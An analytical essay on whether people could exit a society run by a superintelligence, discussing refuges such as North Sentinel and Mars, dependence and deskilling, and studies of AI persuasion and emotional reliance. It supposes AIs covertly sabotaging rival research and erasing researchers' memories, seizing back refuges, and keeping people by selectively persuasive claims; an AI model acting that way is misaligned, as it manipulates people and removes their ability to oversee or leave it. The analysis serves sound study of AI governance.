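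A few people have started to propose places without AI, though not as refuges from a superintelligence. In November 2026, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in Chinese that the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, had voted to ban the commercial distribution, activation and use of AI systems in the city (*美國布盧明頓市政府禁止使用人工智能*, 2026). Offenders would be fined $2,500 a day. The ban would also cover people elsewhere whose actions helped AI agents operate on local networks. It still needed the mayor's signature, or 20 days to pass without one. The report may be unreliable, because it says that all seven council members voted for the ban, and Bloomington's council has nine seats.

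The city could lift the ban only after scientists agreed that AI was 99.9999% safe and 95% of residents consented. A human-only zone might want a rule like this to protect it from a very persuasive AI, which would have to win over almost everybody. But the rule would also let 6% of residents keep a new medicine from the other 94%, and it would not protect the city from a stronger government, since a US state can generally override its cities' laws.

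Other proposals would keep out AI hardware but not AI services. TechRadar's *‘Our corrupt, AI-addicted President cannot be allowed to sacrifice our federal lands’* describes a bill, introduced in the US Congress in 2026, that would permanently ban AI data centres from federal land. Visitors to that land could still use AI, for example to get directions.

### The North Sentinelese

Some people already live in a refuge surrounded by a far more powerful society. The Sentinelese hunt, fish and gather on North Sentinel Island, in India's Andaman Islands. Nobody has been able to count them, but estimates usually range from about 50 to 200. The island covers about 60 square kilometres, so if 100 people live there, each has about 60 hectares, some 300 times the world's cropland per person.

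They have good reasons to avoid outsiders. In 1880 a British colonial officer, Maurice Vidal Portman, took an elderly couple and four children from the island to Port Blair. All of them fell ill and the couple died, so Portman sent the children back. People who have lived apart for so long may have little immunity to common diseases, and a visitor with measles could kill many of them.

A 1956 regulation lets the Indian authorities reserve land for the Andaman tribes and keep outsiders off it. From 1967 until the 1990s, officials and anthropologists occasionally brought coconuts and other gifts to North Sentinel, but then the government stopped the visits. It now forbids anyone to come within about five kilometres of the island, patrols the surrounding waters, and otherwise leaves the islanders alone. After the 2004 tsunami, a helicopter crew flew over to check whether the islanders had survived,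 and a man on the beach aimed an arrow at the helicopter.

Outsiders have broken the rules several times. In 2006 the islanders killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore. In 2018 they killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had paid fishermen to take him there. The police arrested people who had helped him but left his body on the island. In 2025 another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, landed briefly and left a can of Diet Coke and a coconut on the beach. The police arrested him within two days.

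The islanders can drive off a missionary with arrows, but they could not stop the Indian navy, so their isolation depends on decisions made in Delhi and Port Blair without them. In 2018, a few months before Chau's visit, the government dropped a permit requirement for foreigners visiting 29 islands, including North Sentinel, to encourage tourism. The ban on landing there remained, but the islanders would have had no way to object if the government had lifted that too.

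Their neighbours the Jarawa have been less fortunate. A trunk road through the Jarawa reserve brings in tourists and traders. The law was on the Jarawa's side, and in 2002 India's Supreme Court ordered the authorities to close the stretches inside the reserve. But other people wanted the road, and the local administration kept those stretches open.

The Sentinelese case offers some encouragement about living beside a superintelligence, because India, a powerful state, has left a tiny population alone for decades and gained almost nothing by it. But Indian judges, journalists and campaigners can embarrass the government, and hardly anyone badly wants the island. The Sentinelese also never had to escape from Indian rule, so their history shows how a refuge can last but not how people could get to one.

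### The jurisdiction of a rival AI

People who moved to a rival AI's society could use its existing roads, farms and power stations, so they would not need land of their own. But they would need the rival's permission to enter. A rival with no use for human work might admit nobody, because each newcomer would take up a little of its resources.

This destination exists only if no superintelligence has already stopped people from building a rival. Two of the AIs Tegmark imagines would do so. His benevolent dictator forbids people to build a rival, and his Gatekeeper stops anyone from creating a second superintelligence but otherwise interferes in human life as little as it can. Tegmark thinks that several powers are more likely to balance each other if AI improves over years or decades, and that a sudden leap would probably leave one power in charge of the world.

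He also doubts that such a balance would last for millennia. The AIs might merge, or the smartest one might take over. A family that had fled from one AI to the other would then be back under the ruler it had left, or under a merger of the two. Even while the balance held, the family would have escaped only the first AI and would depend just as much on the second.

### A settlement off Earth

People who want the most complete break might leave by spaceship. In *The Meaning of Liberty Beyond Earth* (2015), the astrobiologist Charles Cockell accepts that the size of space could let people escape "external tyranny", which outsiders impose, but he worries more about "internal tyranny", which arises within the group. His earlier *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* (2008) warns that space could nurture "some of the most appalling tyrannies that human society can contrive".

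A dissident who moved to Mars could be vulnerable to coercion because the planet lacks breathable air, liquid water and food. Unlike on Earth, she couldn't simply walk out of town, because she would need a pressurised building to survive, and the people who ran its oxygen plant could threaten to cut off her air. Even without such threats, Cockell expects strict safety rules and strong pressure to conform, because one careless person could kill everybody.

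The energy needs are large too. A person uses about 0.84 kilograms of oxygen a day, and making that much from water takes about 5 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Growing food under lamps would take far more, about 100 kilowatt-hours a day for each resident if the crops stored 2.5% of the electricity as food energy. Whoever controlled the power station would control the food as well as the air.

Residents would also find it hard to tell a necessary rule from an excuse. In a chapter of Cockell's book, the novelist Stephen Baxter discusses Tom Godwin's 1954 story "The Cold Equations", in which a girl stows away on a ship that has too little fuel to carry her. The rules require the pilot to put her out of the airlock. The critic Paul Kincaid objected that people, not the laws of physics, had caused her death, because they had designed a ship with no margin for error and relied on a sign to keep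 stowaways out. Baxter sums up the authoritarian's argument as "Because there is vacuum beyond that bulkhead, you must do as I say." Cockell points out that people can also mistake a rule that keeps them alive for despotism.

Cockell's remedy is to design settlements so that no one can control everything. In *Freedom Engineering in Space*, an interview with Space Settlement Progress, he recommends several oxygen plants, greenhouses that also make oxygen, and more than one company with rockets, because a single provider could trap everybody by refusing to fly. He would limit the cameras and microphones that engineers use to check buildings for damage, since a ruler could also use them to spy on people. He would publish who produces the oxygen and who pays for it, and he suggests choosing some residents by lot to attend meetings about it. The interviewer objects that backing up everything would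 never end, so some critical systems will always lack a backup, and a tyrant would target those. Cockell concedes that a determined despot could still take over, but says that fewer single points of control leave fewer ways to do it. Ian Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies* (2022), also looks to institutions to reduce the political risks of expanding into space.

Cockell is writing about human despots. With a superintelligence, much would depend on who built and ran the settlement. If the AI supplied the ships and ran the oxygen plants, moving to Mars would still be internal exit despite the distance, and the AI would have more control over people there than it had on Earth. If the settlers ran everything themselves, they would have left the AI's services but might live under a human ruler who controlled their oxygen.

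### A refuge that lasts only while the AI allows it

At all four destinations, people would still be in the superintelligence's power if it could end their refuge whenever it liked, even if it never interfered with them. They would be like the slave of Pettit's kindly master. They might avoid anything that could annoy the AI, such as taking in a critic it disliked.

A superintelligence might let people who left live undisturbed because doing so would take few resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on an online forum, argues that even a slight concern for human welfare could be enough. The essay also assumes that if humanity survives, it will live under superintelligent governance, in which case no one could leave completely.

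One reader replied that an AI surrounding the sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only about one part in two billion of the sun's light. For someone with $10 billion, the equivalent gift would be about $5, but billionaires don't give $5 to everyone who would like it. Another reader pointed out that people do spend money on endangered species, and that a similar effort by AIs would keep humanity alive. The two readers disagree about whether an AI would care enough to give up the sunlight. Even if it did, the people in the refuge would be safe only for as long as it kept caring.

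Small countries are in a similar position. Iceland has no army, yet no powerful country seems to control it. It is safe largely because a country that invaded it would have to face several others. Perhaps several superintelligences could guarantee a refuge in the same way.

The arrangement has a mixed record among humans. In 1839 Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. Germany, by then unified under Prussian leadership, invaded Belgium in 1914. Britain went to war to honor its guarantee, but German troops still occupied most of the country for four years. Guarantors may punish an attacker without saving the refuge, and a war between superintelligences might destroy it.

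Adding guarantors helps only if they would not all abandon the refuge together. If each of three AIs had a 10% chance of abandoning it, and their decisions were independent, the chance of all three doing so would be one in a thousand. But the AIs could talk to each other, and if they agreed to divide the land between them, all three would abandon the refuge together. Tegmark's doubts about a lasting balance between AIs also apply here.

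Distance has the advantage of not depending on anyone's promise. *Outrunning the law* (Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2015) considers groups that flee into space at a significant fraction of the speed of light. It concludes that a spacefaring group of reasonable size could escape fairly easily if it could keep building new factories from whatever materials it found.

A rough calculation, which is not theirs, shows how much this depends on the pursuer. If the settlers travel at speed v and the pursuer sets out T years later at a higher speed w, it catches them after

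t = vT / (w − v)

years of pursuit. With a start of 20 years at 10% of the speed of light, the settlers are two light-years ahead. A pursuer at 11% needs 200 years to close the gap, but one at 50% needs only five.

The settlers also have to stop somewhere. The nearest star to the sun is about 4.2 light-years away, so they would arrive 42 years after leaving, and even the slow pursuer would get there 16 years later. They would be safe only if they kept going, or if the AI didn't know or care where they were. A superintelligence could also get there first. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a powerful group might expand into space early to prevent anyone from escaping. Distance protects people best if they leave before the AI can build fast ships, but they may not be able to build any then either.

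The AI could also hand over land, fuel, seed and machines before anyone left. The refuge would then survive if the AI stopped sending supplies, at least until the reserves ran out. But the AI would still be strong enough to attack the refuge and take the land back. To deter it, the settlers would need something that could hurt the AI, such as control of a power station it depended on.

The settlers might not need to be able to hurt the AI much to keep it out of their valley. If it would gain almost nothing by taking the valley, the prospect of a small loss, such as a power station, could be enough to deter it, just as a farmer may leave a wasps' nest alone in a field he doesn't use. This works only while the AI sees the refuge as unimportant. If it thought the settlers were about to build a dangerous weapon, the prospect of losing a power station might not stop it.

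### Reasons to limit refuges

Some of the AI's reasons for interfering could be good. Twenty people in a remote valley might engineer a disease that killed millions outside it, or build a second superintelligence with worse goals than the first. A well-meaning ruler would want to prevent both, and most of the people it governs would probably agree.

Tegmark's Gatekeeper is a hypothetical superintelligence that prevents anyone from building a rival. It watches for attempts, tries to discourage the researchers and sabotages their work if they persist. It might even use tiny machines to erase their memories of the work. People who gave up a superintelligence's services and moved to a territory without advanced AI could therefore still be under its authority. It could monitor their laboratories, and perhaps their brains, without their knowledge.

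A narrower arrangement might be possible. The agreement could list a few banned technologies, and human inspectors from the refuge and elsewhere could check for them openly. The people in the refuge would have to consent to any change to the list. Otherwise the AI could add ordinary technologies to it and use them as grounds for an invasion. But human inspectors might miss things that a superintelligence would spot, so a cautious AI might not accept this arrangement. The disagreement would be hard to settle, because the AI would know far more than anyone else about which technologies were dangerous.

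The other likely reason is concern for the people in the refuge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised a similar worry in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on the benefits of AI. He feared that the people least able to make good decisions would refuse technologies that could help them decide better, and that this could create "a dystopian underclass". He called this "the opt-out problem" and compared such people to the anti-vaccine movement and the Luddites. Richard North quotes the passage in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei’s 2024 essay* (2025).

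Amodei was writing about people refusing AI in ordinary societies, not about refuges, and his worry alone doesn't justify forcing anything on anyone. But a superintelligence could use the same reasoning to argue that a refuge should not exist. North replies that people might reasonably refuse some uses of AI and accept others, such as avoiding it on social media while using it for their health. A refuge could be similarly selective and import medicines, though it would then depend on whoever made them.

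The concern is most serious for children. A refuge of 20,000 people might have 300 births a year. Nearly 4% of the world's children now die before the age of five, and at that rate about 11 of those 300 would die. A superintelligence might be able to save almost all of them. Unlike an adult who refuses treatment, a baby has not chosen to take the risk of living without medicine. Courts in many countries already order blood transfusions for children whose parents refuse them on religious grounds.

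India does not send doctors to vaccinate the children of North Sentinel. The islanders would resist, and the visit might bring the diseases it was meant to prevent. A superintelligence that could deliver a vaccine safely would not have those reasons for staying away. To respect the refuge, it would have to let children die whom it could easily have saved, and it might find this harder to justify the better its values were.

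As a compromise, people in the refuge could have a right to leave it. Parents could take a sick child to a hospital outside and come back, and every teenager could spend some time in the AI's society before deciding where to live. Somebody would have to make sure that the refuge's elders told the children about these options, as UniGov's teachers do in Alexander's archipelago. If the AI sent the teachers, it would be permanently present in every classroom of a refuge people had founded to get away from it.

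## Whether dependence on AI-run infrastructure makes leaving impossible in practice

The parents who founded a refuge would give up the AI's hospital, grain, electricity and medicines. Many residents might decide that they couldn't survive without these. Even if the AI had never turned anyone back at the border, they would then be about as free to leave as the passenger on Hume's ship, who would die in the ocean if he left.

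Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a similar problem for people who want to switch an AI off. An organisation may keep the legal authority to stop a system, and physical access to its machines, but find both increasingly hard to use because nothing else can do the system's work. They think the important question is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", whatever rights people have on paper. Their analysis is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens. It is about control of AI rather than emigration, but a right to leave could become useless in the same way.

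Residents might depend on supplies from the AI, skills they no longer practise, and people who would stay behind. In the comparison used earlier, a resident stays as long as S ≥ O − C. Losing supplies or skills mostly lowers O, the value of her life outside, while parting from people mostly raises C, the cost of getting there. Both make her less likely to leave, even if everyone follows the rules.

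### Supplies

Some supplies would run out much sooner than others. A family could live for months on stored grain and heat its house with wood, but a man with type 1 diabetes would need a new source of insulin almost as soon as his stock ran out. A resident's savings might lose their value on the first day. If they are entries in the AI's accounts, they are worth only what people outside will give for them.

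Nobody has studied a population that gets everything from an AI, but researchers have studied people who depend on a spouse or a state. Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a survey of how people fare without ordinary paid work. They cite a study in which financial independence helped women leave unhappy marriages but did not make satisfied women more likely to divorce. If the same held in a society run by a superintelligence, making residents less dependent would mainly help those who already wanted to leave.

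Divorce after the age of 50 shows how dependence can build up. Chan and colleagues report that women's standard of living then falls by 45% on average, compared with 21% for men. They explain that women have more often given up paid work to raise children, which reduces their later earnings even if they have a job when the marriage ends. This loss grows over decades, even in a happy marriage. Similarly, a resident of an AI-run society who waited until the AI treated her badly before learning to support herself would probably have waited too long.

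In the Gulf states, much of the population has depended on the state for work. In 2001 most of these states employed more than 60% of their national workforce in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. The jobs paid well, and wellbeing was generally high. After oil prices crashed in the 2010s, governments tried to move citizens into private firms, but many would not accept the wages those firms offered. Governments also cut subsidies on necessities. When people objected, the authorities often restricted civic life and increased repression.

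This could have happened without anyone intending a trap. Good public jobs made private ones look worse, much as a pay rise gives Kukathas's worker more to lose by resigning. An AI that fed people well could have the same effect, by making farming look less attractive as the AI's food improved. The Gulf states are a loose comparison, however. They had authoritarian governments before the oil price fell, so dependence was probably only one cause of the repression. Divorce is a loose comparison too, because a settler in an empty valley would lack the shops and employers that a divorced woman still has around her.

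### Moving to another provider

A resident who feared life without an AI could move to a rival AI's society, where she would still have electricity and medicine. Users of AI companions in China made a much smaller move of this kind in 2026. On 10 April, five state agencies issued rules for AI services that simulate human personalities, effective 15 July. Several large companies restricted or withdrew the companions their users had created, while other services continued with changes.

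Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, studied how users reacted on the social network RedNote between 10 April and 10 August. They used a language model to identify 1,556 relevant posts and sampled 120 of them, of which 89 were still online when they collected the discussions. They analysed those 89 posts, along with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies.

Some users moved their companions to another service, which let them resume their conversations and stop relying on the company that had failed them. But the new company controlled the model, the memory system and the rules, and was subject to the same national regulations. Some users worried that it would remove their companions too. Others considered running a model on their own computers, which would give them more control but require equipment and technical skill. One person who was advised to do this replied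 that they didn't have a computer. Users could also build their own software around a model rented from a company, but the company could still withdraw the model.

Copying the records didn't ensure that the same companion came back. Some users found that a transferred companion remembered their history and talked as it used to, while others felt they were talking to a stranger. Yuan and colleagues chose their sample for variety, so they can't say how common each experience was, and the sample excludes people who left without posting.

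An AI companion is also harder to replace than most things a resident depends on. A rival's electricity works just as well as the first supplier's, so moving might solve most of a resident's problems with supplies. Medical care could be hard to replace too, if the rival's systems couldn't interpret thirty years of the first AI's records.

### Skills that people no longer practise

A rival or a full warehouse can replace missing supplies quickly. Neither can quickly replace a skill that nobody has practised for twenty years.

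Some of the best evidence on how AI affects skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can now mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. One measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

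In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology that doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations after they began to use AI. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, and looked only at examinations done without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Because the study only compared results before and after, a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

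*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a Norwegian trial. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They counted how many of the colonoscopies found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

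| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. When the doctors no longer had it, neither group's results differed significantly from where they started, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. A decline is still possible, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

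AI may even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

So the evidence doesn't establish that a few months of AI help makes doctors worse. It also concerns only mild dependence, because these doctors all still held the instrument and looked for growths themselves. If an AI did the whole examination, human doctors would get no practice, and after forty years nearly everyone who had done one would have retired. Studies of working doctors can't measure that loss, but it would surely be much larger than anything seen in Poland or Norway.

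### An illustration: 10,000 people who lose 5% a year

Small yearly losses could remove a community's ability to leave long before anyone noticed. The numbers in this illustration are invented. A community of 10,000 under the AI's rule could at first meet 90% of its ordinary needs unaided. Everyone would survive, on hard rations, as long as it could meet 60%. Each year it loses 5% of its remaining capacity, as skilled people retire and old machines rust. After t years it can meet

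90 × 0.95^t

per cent of its needs. That is 62.9% after seven years and 59.7% after eight, so from the eighth year the community can no longer leave together and keep everyone alive. After 20 years it can meet 32.3%, enough to keep about 5,400 people alive on the same rations. Nothing would seem to happen in the eighth year, because the AI's deliveries would still arrive every morning.

Now suppose the community spends a few weeks each year running its farms, clinics and power station without the AI, and that this practice restores g percentage points of capacity. If K is this year's capacity, next year's is

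0.95K + g.

If practice adds g percentage points a year, capacity settles towards 20g percent over time. With two points a year, it falls towards 40% and drops below the threshold in year 18, ten years later than without practice. With three points, it approaches 60% but never falls below it.

| Year | No practice | Practice restores 2 points a year | Practice restores 3 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
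| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 8 | 59.7% | 73.2% | 79.9% |
| 20 | 32.3% | 57.9% | 70.8% |
| 30 | 19.3% | 50.7% | 66.4% |

A community can score well on a single percentage measure of self-sufficiency and still be unable to keep some of its members alive. If it could grow nearly all its food but make no insulin, members who depend on insulin would die soon after it left. People would need to practice running each essential service on their own to find out which ones they couldn't run.

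Sienicki and Sienicki recommend much the same for institutions that rely on AI: independent fallback systems, human experts who keep their skills, and tested transitions. They point out that a fallback must not be vulnerable to the failure it is meant to cover. If the community's spare power station ran on the AI's software, a successful yearly practice would not show that the community could manage without the AI.

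Practice would also be unpopular. People who had eaten well for ten years would have to spend several weeks a year with worse food and slower medical care, to prepare for a departure that most of them didn't want. Residents who were happy with the AI might reasonably ask why they should take part. Volunteers could do most of the practice, but then they would be the ones with the skills, and everyone else's chance of leaving would depend on those volunteers coming too.

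### People who stay behind

A woman might be able to farm and still be unable to leave, because her mother needs dialysis and only the AI provides it. The AI has done nothing wrong by treating her mother well, but better treatment makes it harder for the daughter to leave.

Leavers would also need each other's skills. A surgeon who leaves alone can't do much without an anaesthetist, and a village with one doctor has no working doctor when she falls ill. Suppose a settlement needs 500 people to support a school, a clinic and a mill. Six hundred residents would go if they were sure enough others were going, but each expects too few to turn up, so they all stay, and an observer might conclude that nobody wanted to leave.

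The 600 could solve this problem by signing a list that commits them to leaving only once it has 500 names. An AI that took the right to leave seriously would let the list circulate, but one that wanted to keep its people could legally offer the only midwife on the list a better job, which might be enough to stop the other 499 from leaving.

### Laws that keep an offline route open

Some governments already protect people who don't want to rely on digital systems. In June 2023, 94% of voters in Geneva approved a right to "digital integrity", according to IamExpat's *The right to be offline*. Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right* explains that this includes a right to an offline life, which guarantees that state services will never become entirely digital. Neuchâtel followed in November 2024, with 91.51% voting yes on a turnout of 28.74%, according to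 The Swiss Times' *Neuchâtel enshrines the right to digital integrity* (2024). The Grand Conseil de Neuchâtel, the cantonal parliament, drew up the constitutional article, which lists the right to an offline life without defining it.

Geneva's right mostly reinforced rules that already existed. Under the Canton of Geneva's law on online administration, using online services is optional, and they don't replace service at a counter or by post. Residents can therefore still avoid the website, but the offices rely on it more and more. According to a cantonal bill, more than 150 procedures are available online, and this channel is vital for some offices because it automates their work. In its plans for online government, the canton still aims to digitise services faster.

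A resident of Geneva can hand in a paper form, but that helps her little in a breakdown if the clerk can't process it without a computer. This right spares her from using the system herself, but it doesn't oblige the canton to remain able to work without it. A community that wanted to leave a superintelligence would need that ability.

Zurich's voters faced a similar choice on 30 November 2025 and rejected both an initiative and a milder counterproposal, as the cantonal government recorded in *Kantonale Volksabstimmung vom 30. November 2025, Feststellung der Rechtskraft der Ergebnisse* (2025). Kantonsrat Zürich's *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2025) sets out both proposals. The initiative demanded a right to an offline life, while the counterproposal would have let people use state services by non-digital means, though the law could make exceptions.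 The cantonal government objected to the initiative because running parallel channels would cost a great deal. It also pointed out that a canton can't regulate dealings between private parties, so the right would not have required a bank to keep its counter open.

On 8 March 2026, more than 73% of Swiss voters backed a government plan to put the availability of cash in the federal constitution, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Put Cash Into Constitution to Guard Against Its Demise* (2026). A rival proposal from the Swiss Freedom Movement got 45.6%. Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia already had constitutional protection for cash, according to CashEssentials' *Switzerland voters overwhelmingly choose to protect cash use in the constitution*. But the Swiss amendment protects the supply of notes and coins and doesn't oblige a café to take them, so someone without a bank card still depends on whether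 other people will accept cash.

Damien Cottier, a member of the Swiss parliament, argued that a federal right to digital integrity would be "more symbolic than useful". That seems too harsh if the right helps a pensioner who can't use a website renew her permit. Unlike these laws, though, an agreement with a superintelligence would have to provide for clinics, mills and workshops that people could run without the AI. These would be expensive, and the agreement would have to ensure that someone paid for them every year, including years in which nobody left.

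### A dowry from the AI

If a community had already lost the ability to support itself, the AI could give it an exit dowry, a stock of supplies to live on in the years after leaving. Taylor's vouchers would pay only for the journey. The dowry would make leaving possible in practice only if the settlers could support themselves by the time it ran out.

Suppose the community in the illustration leaves when it can meet only 30% of its needs and must meet 60% to survive. Outside, its people practise every day and gain five percentage points a year. They fall short by 30 points in the first year, 25 in the second, and so on, down to 5 in the sixth. The shortfalls add up to 105 points, so a dowry of slightly more than one year's ordinary supplies would keep everyone alive. If they gained only one point a year, they would need help for 30 years and a dowry of more than four and a half years' supplies,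 and if they learned nothing, no dowry would be large enough.

What the AI gave the settlers when they left would affect how fast they learned. A pump that the village blacksmith can repair would be more useful to them than a better one with sealed parts. Farmers can save seed from traditional varieties, but they usually have to buy hybrid seed again each year, because the next generation doesn't reliably resemble its parents. Insulin spoils within a few years even in a refrigerator, so the settlers would need the means to make it and people who knew how.

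The AI might prefer to give the settlers their supplies in yearly instalments, which would reduce waste and let it correct mistakes, but the settlers would then have to stay on good terms with it. If it handed everything over at the start, a fire or a thief could ruin them unless they kept the supplies in several places.

Even a dowry with no conditions could prolong dependence. Settlers with free flour have less reason to grow wheat, much as Gulf citizens with good public jobs had less reason to take private ones. Deliveries that shrank on a fixed schedule would give settlers a reason to learn to farm. But a kind AI might find it hard to keep to the schedule. If a harvest failed, the AI would presumably send food, and settlers who expected this might not store any.

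Settlers could test whether they can manage without the AI before committing themselves. They could live outside for a year on their own work and stored supplies, with the AI ready to help in an emergency, then count their remaining supplies and decide whether to go on. Some people would learn from the trial that they couldn't leave. If the settlers couldn't keep a dialysis machine running, a patient who needed one would have to stay with the AI or find a rival that would take her.

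## Whether people would still want to leave and know that they could

Some residents could manage well outside and still never think of leaving. They may like their lives, but the AI may also have taught them, entertained them and answered their questions since childhood without giving them a reason to look elsewhere. A right to leave does little to protect someone who has never wondered about leaving, so it matters whether her decision to stay is really her own.

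### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that have narrowed to what a person can get. The fox has stopped wanting the grapes because wanting them was frustrating, and he hasn't noticed the change. He isn't lying, and nobody has talked him out of wanting them. Elster contrasted him with people who deliberately train themselves to be content with what they have.

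Rulers benefit when their subjects stop hoping for more, but Elster warned against concluding that the rulers must have arranged this, since people can become resigned on their own. People living under a superintelligence might therefore become resigned simply because they could not leave, even if it had never tried to influence them.

A resident who is genuinely content knows roughly what life outside is like, could have it, and prefers to stay. Another resident may want to stay because the AI set out to convince her. Changing what someone wants can be benign, as when a doctor talks a patient out of smoking, but it is worrying when a ruler does it to keep its subjects from leaving.

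In a survey, all of these people would say that they want to stay. Telling them apart would require changing their circumstances and seeing whether their answers changed. Elster suggested that wants that have adapted to a situation should change back when the situation does, whereas wants learned from experience tend to last. The table extends his idea to a society run by a superintelligence.

| What changes | Honest contentment | Adaptive preference | Persuasion by the AI |
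|---|---|---|---|
| A good way out opens | She still wants to stay | She becomes curious about leaving | She still wants to stay |
| She hears from people the AI doesn't control | Little changes | Little changes while she still can't go | She may change her mind |
| The AI stops discussing the subject with her for a year | Little changes | Little changes | Her conviction may fade |

These are rough predictions. A person can be content, resigned and persuaded at the same time, and someone who gave up on the outside world forty years ago may not become curious as soon as a road opens. If the AI persuaded someone of something true, letters from other people might only confirm it.

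### How far AI can change people's minds

The best evidence on deliberate persuasion comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

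The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points on average, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than one point. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model combining everything that worked would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5.

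Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the March version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be why the models were persuasive, because a model that the researchers told to make things up was no more convincing. So even under a rule against lying, an AI might persuade its residents to stay by choosing which true things to tell them.

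People are harder to persuade once they have made up their minds. Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Lin, Czarnek and colleagues also ran studies in Canada and Poland, and found that about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to real campaigns (Nature Asia, 2025).

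No single method makes every model more persuasive. In later experiments, Claude and Grok became more persuasive when instructed to rely on information, but GPT became much less persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the main limit outside the laboratory is attention, because few people will choose to sit through a long political argument with a chatbot. That limit might disappear in a society where people talked to the AI all day about their work, their health and their children. Suppose one conversation moves a resident 10 points and 40% of the effect survives for four weeks. If she has such a conversation every four weeks, the effect builds up to

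10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points.

If the effect fades at a steady rate, about 80% of it survives each week, so weekly conversations would build up to about 49 points. The real figure would probably be much lower, because people get harder to persuade as they hear the same case again. No experiment has tested this over years. But the effect of a single nine-minute conversation is probably a poor guide to what a lifetime of them could do.

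### Wanting an AI's company

People may also want to stay because they would miss the AI. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often start getting emotional support from an AI by accident. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague it is for, and gets a kind reply. The next time she wants support, she may go to the AI first.

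Shi and colleagues' main evidence comes from people who had a personal conversation with ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Their preference for humans as a source of support fell by 10.3%, and their preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among people who could talk about anything, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences changed little among people who discussed impersonal topics. Shi and colleagues don't say whether these figures are percentage points or percentages of the starting level. They note that the answers are self-reported and may not match what people do.

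Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) first described the trial behind these figures in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They enrolled 2,539 Americans and randomly assigned them to different kinds of conversation for at least five minutes a day. Their analysis covers the 981 who completed the study. Only the later paper reports the question about preferring humans or AI.

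In the original results, though, people in the personal conversations ended up slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who could talk about anything, by about 0.06 on a five-point scale. This doesn't contradict the later finding, because someone can prefer something without being upset to lose it. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have changed without one. The impersonal group provides a partial comparison, but so many people dropped out or were excluded that the groups may no longer have been alike.

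*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial that measured more directly whether people enjoyed the AI or just wanted more of it. The researchers altered the internal workings of a language model to make it friendlier or more distant, then assigned 2,028 adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who had talked to the friendlier versions felt sadder when conversations ended. At the end of the month they were also keener to seek out AI companionship in future, though their emotional and social health was no better.

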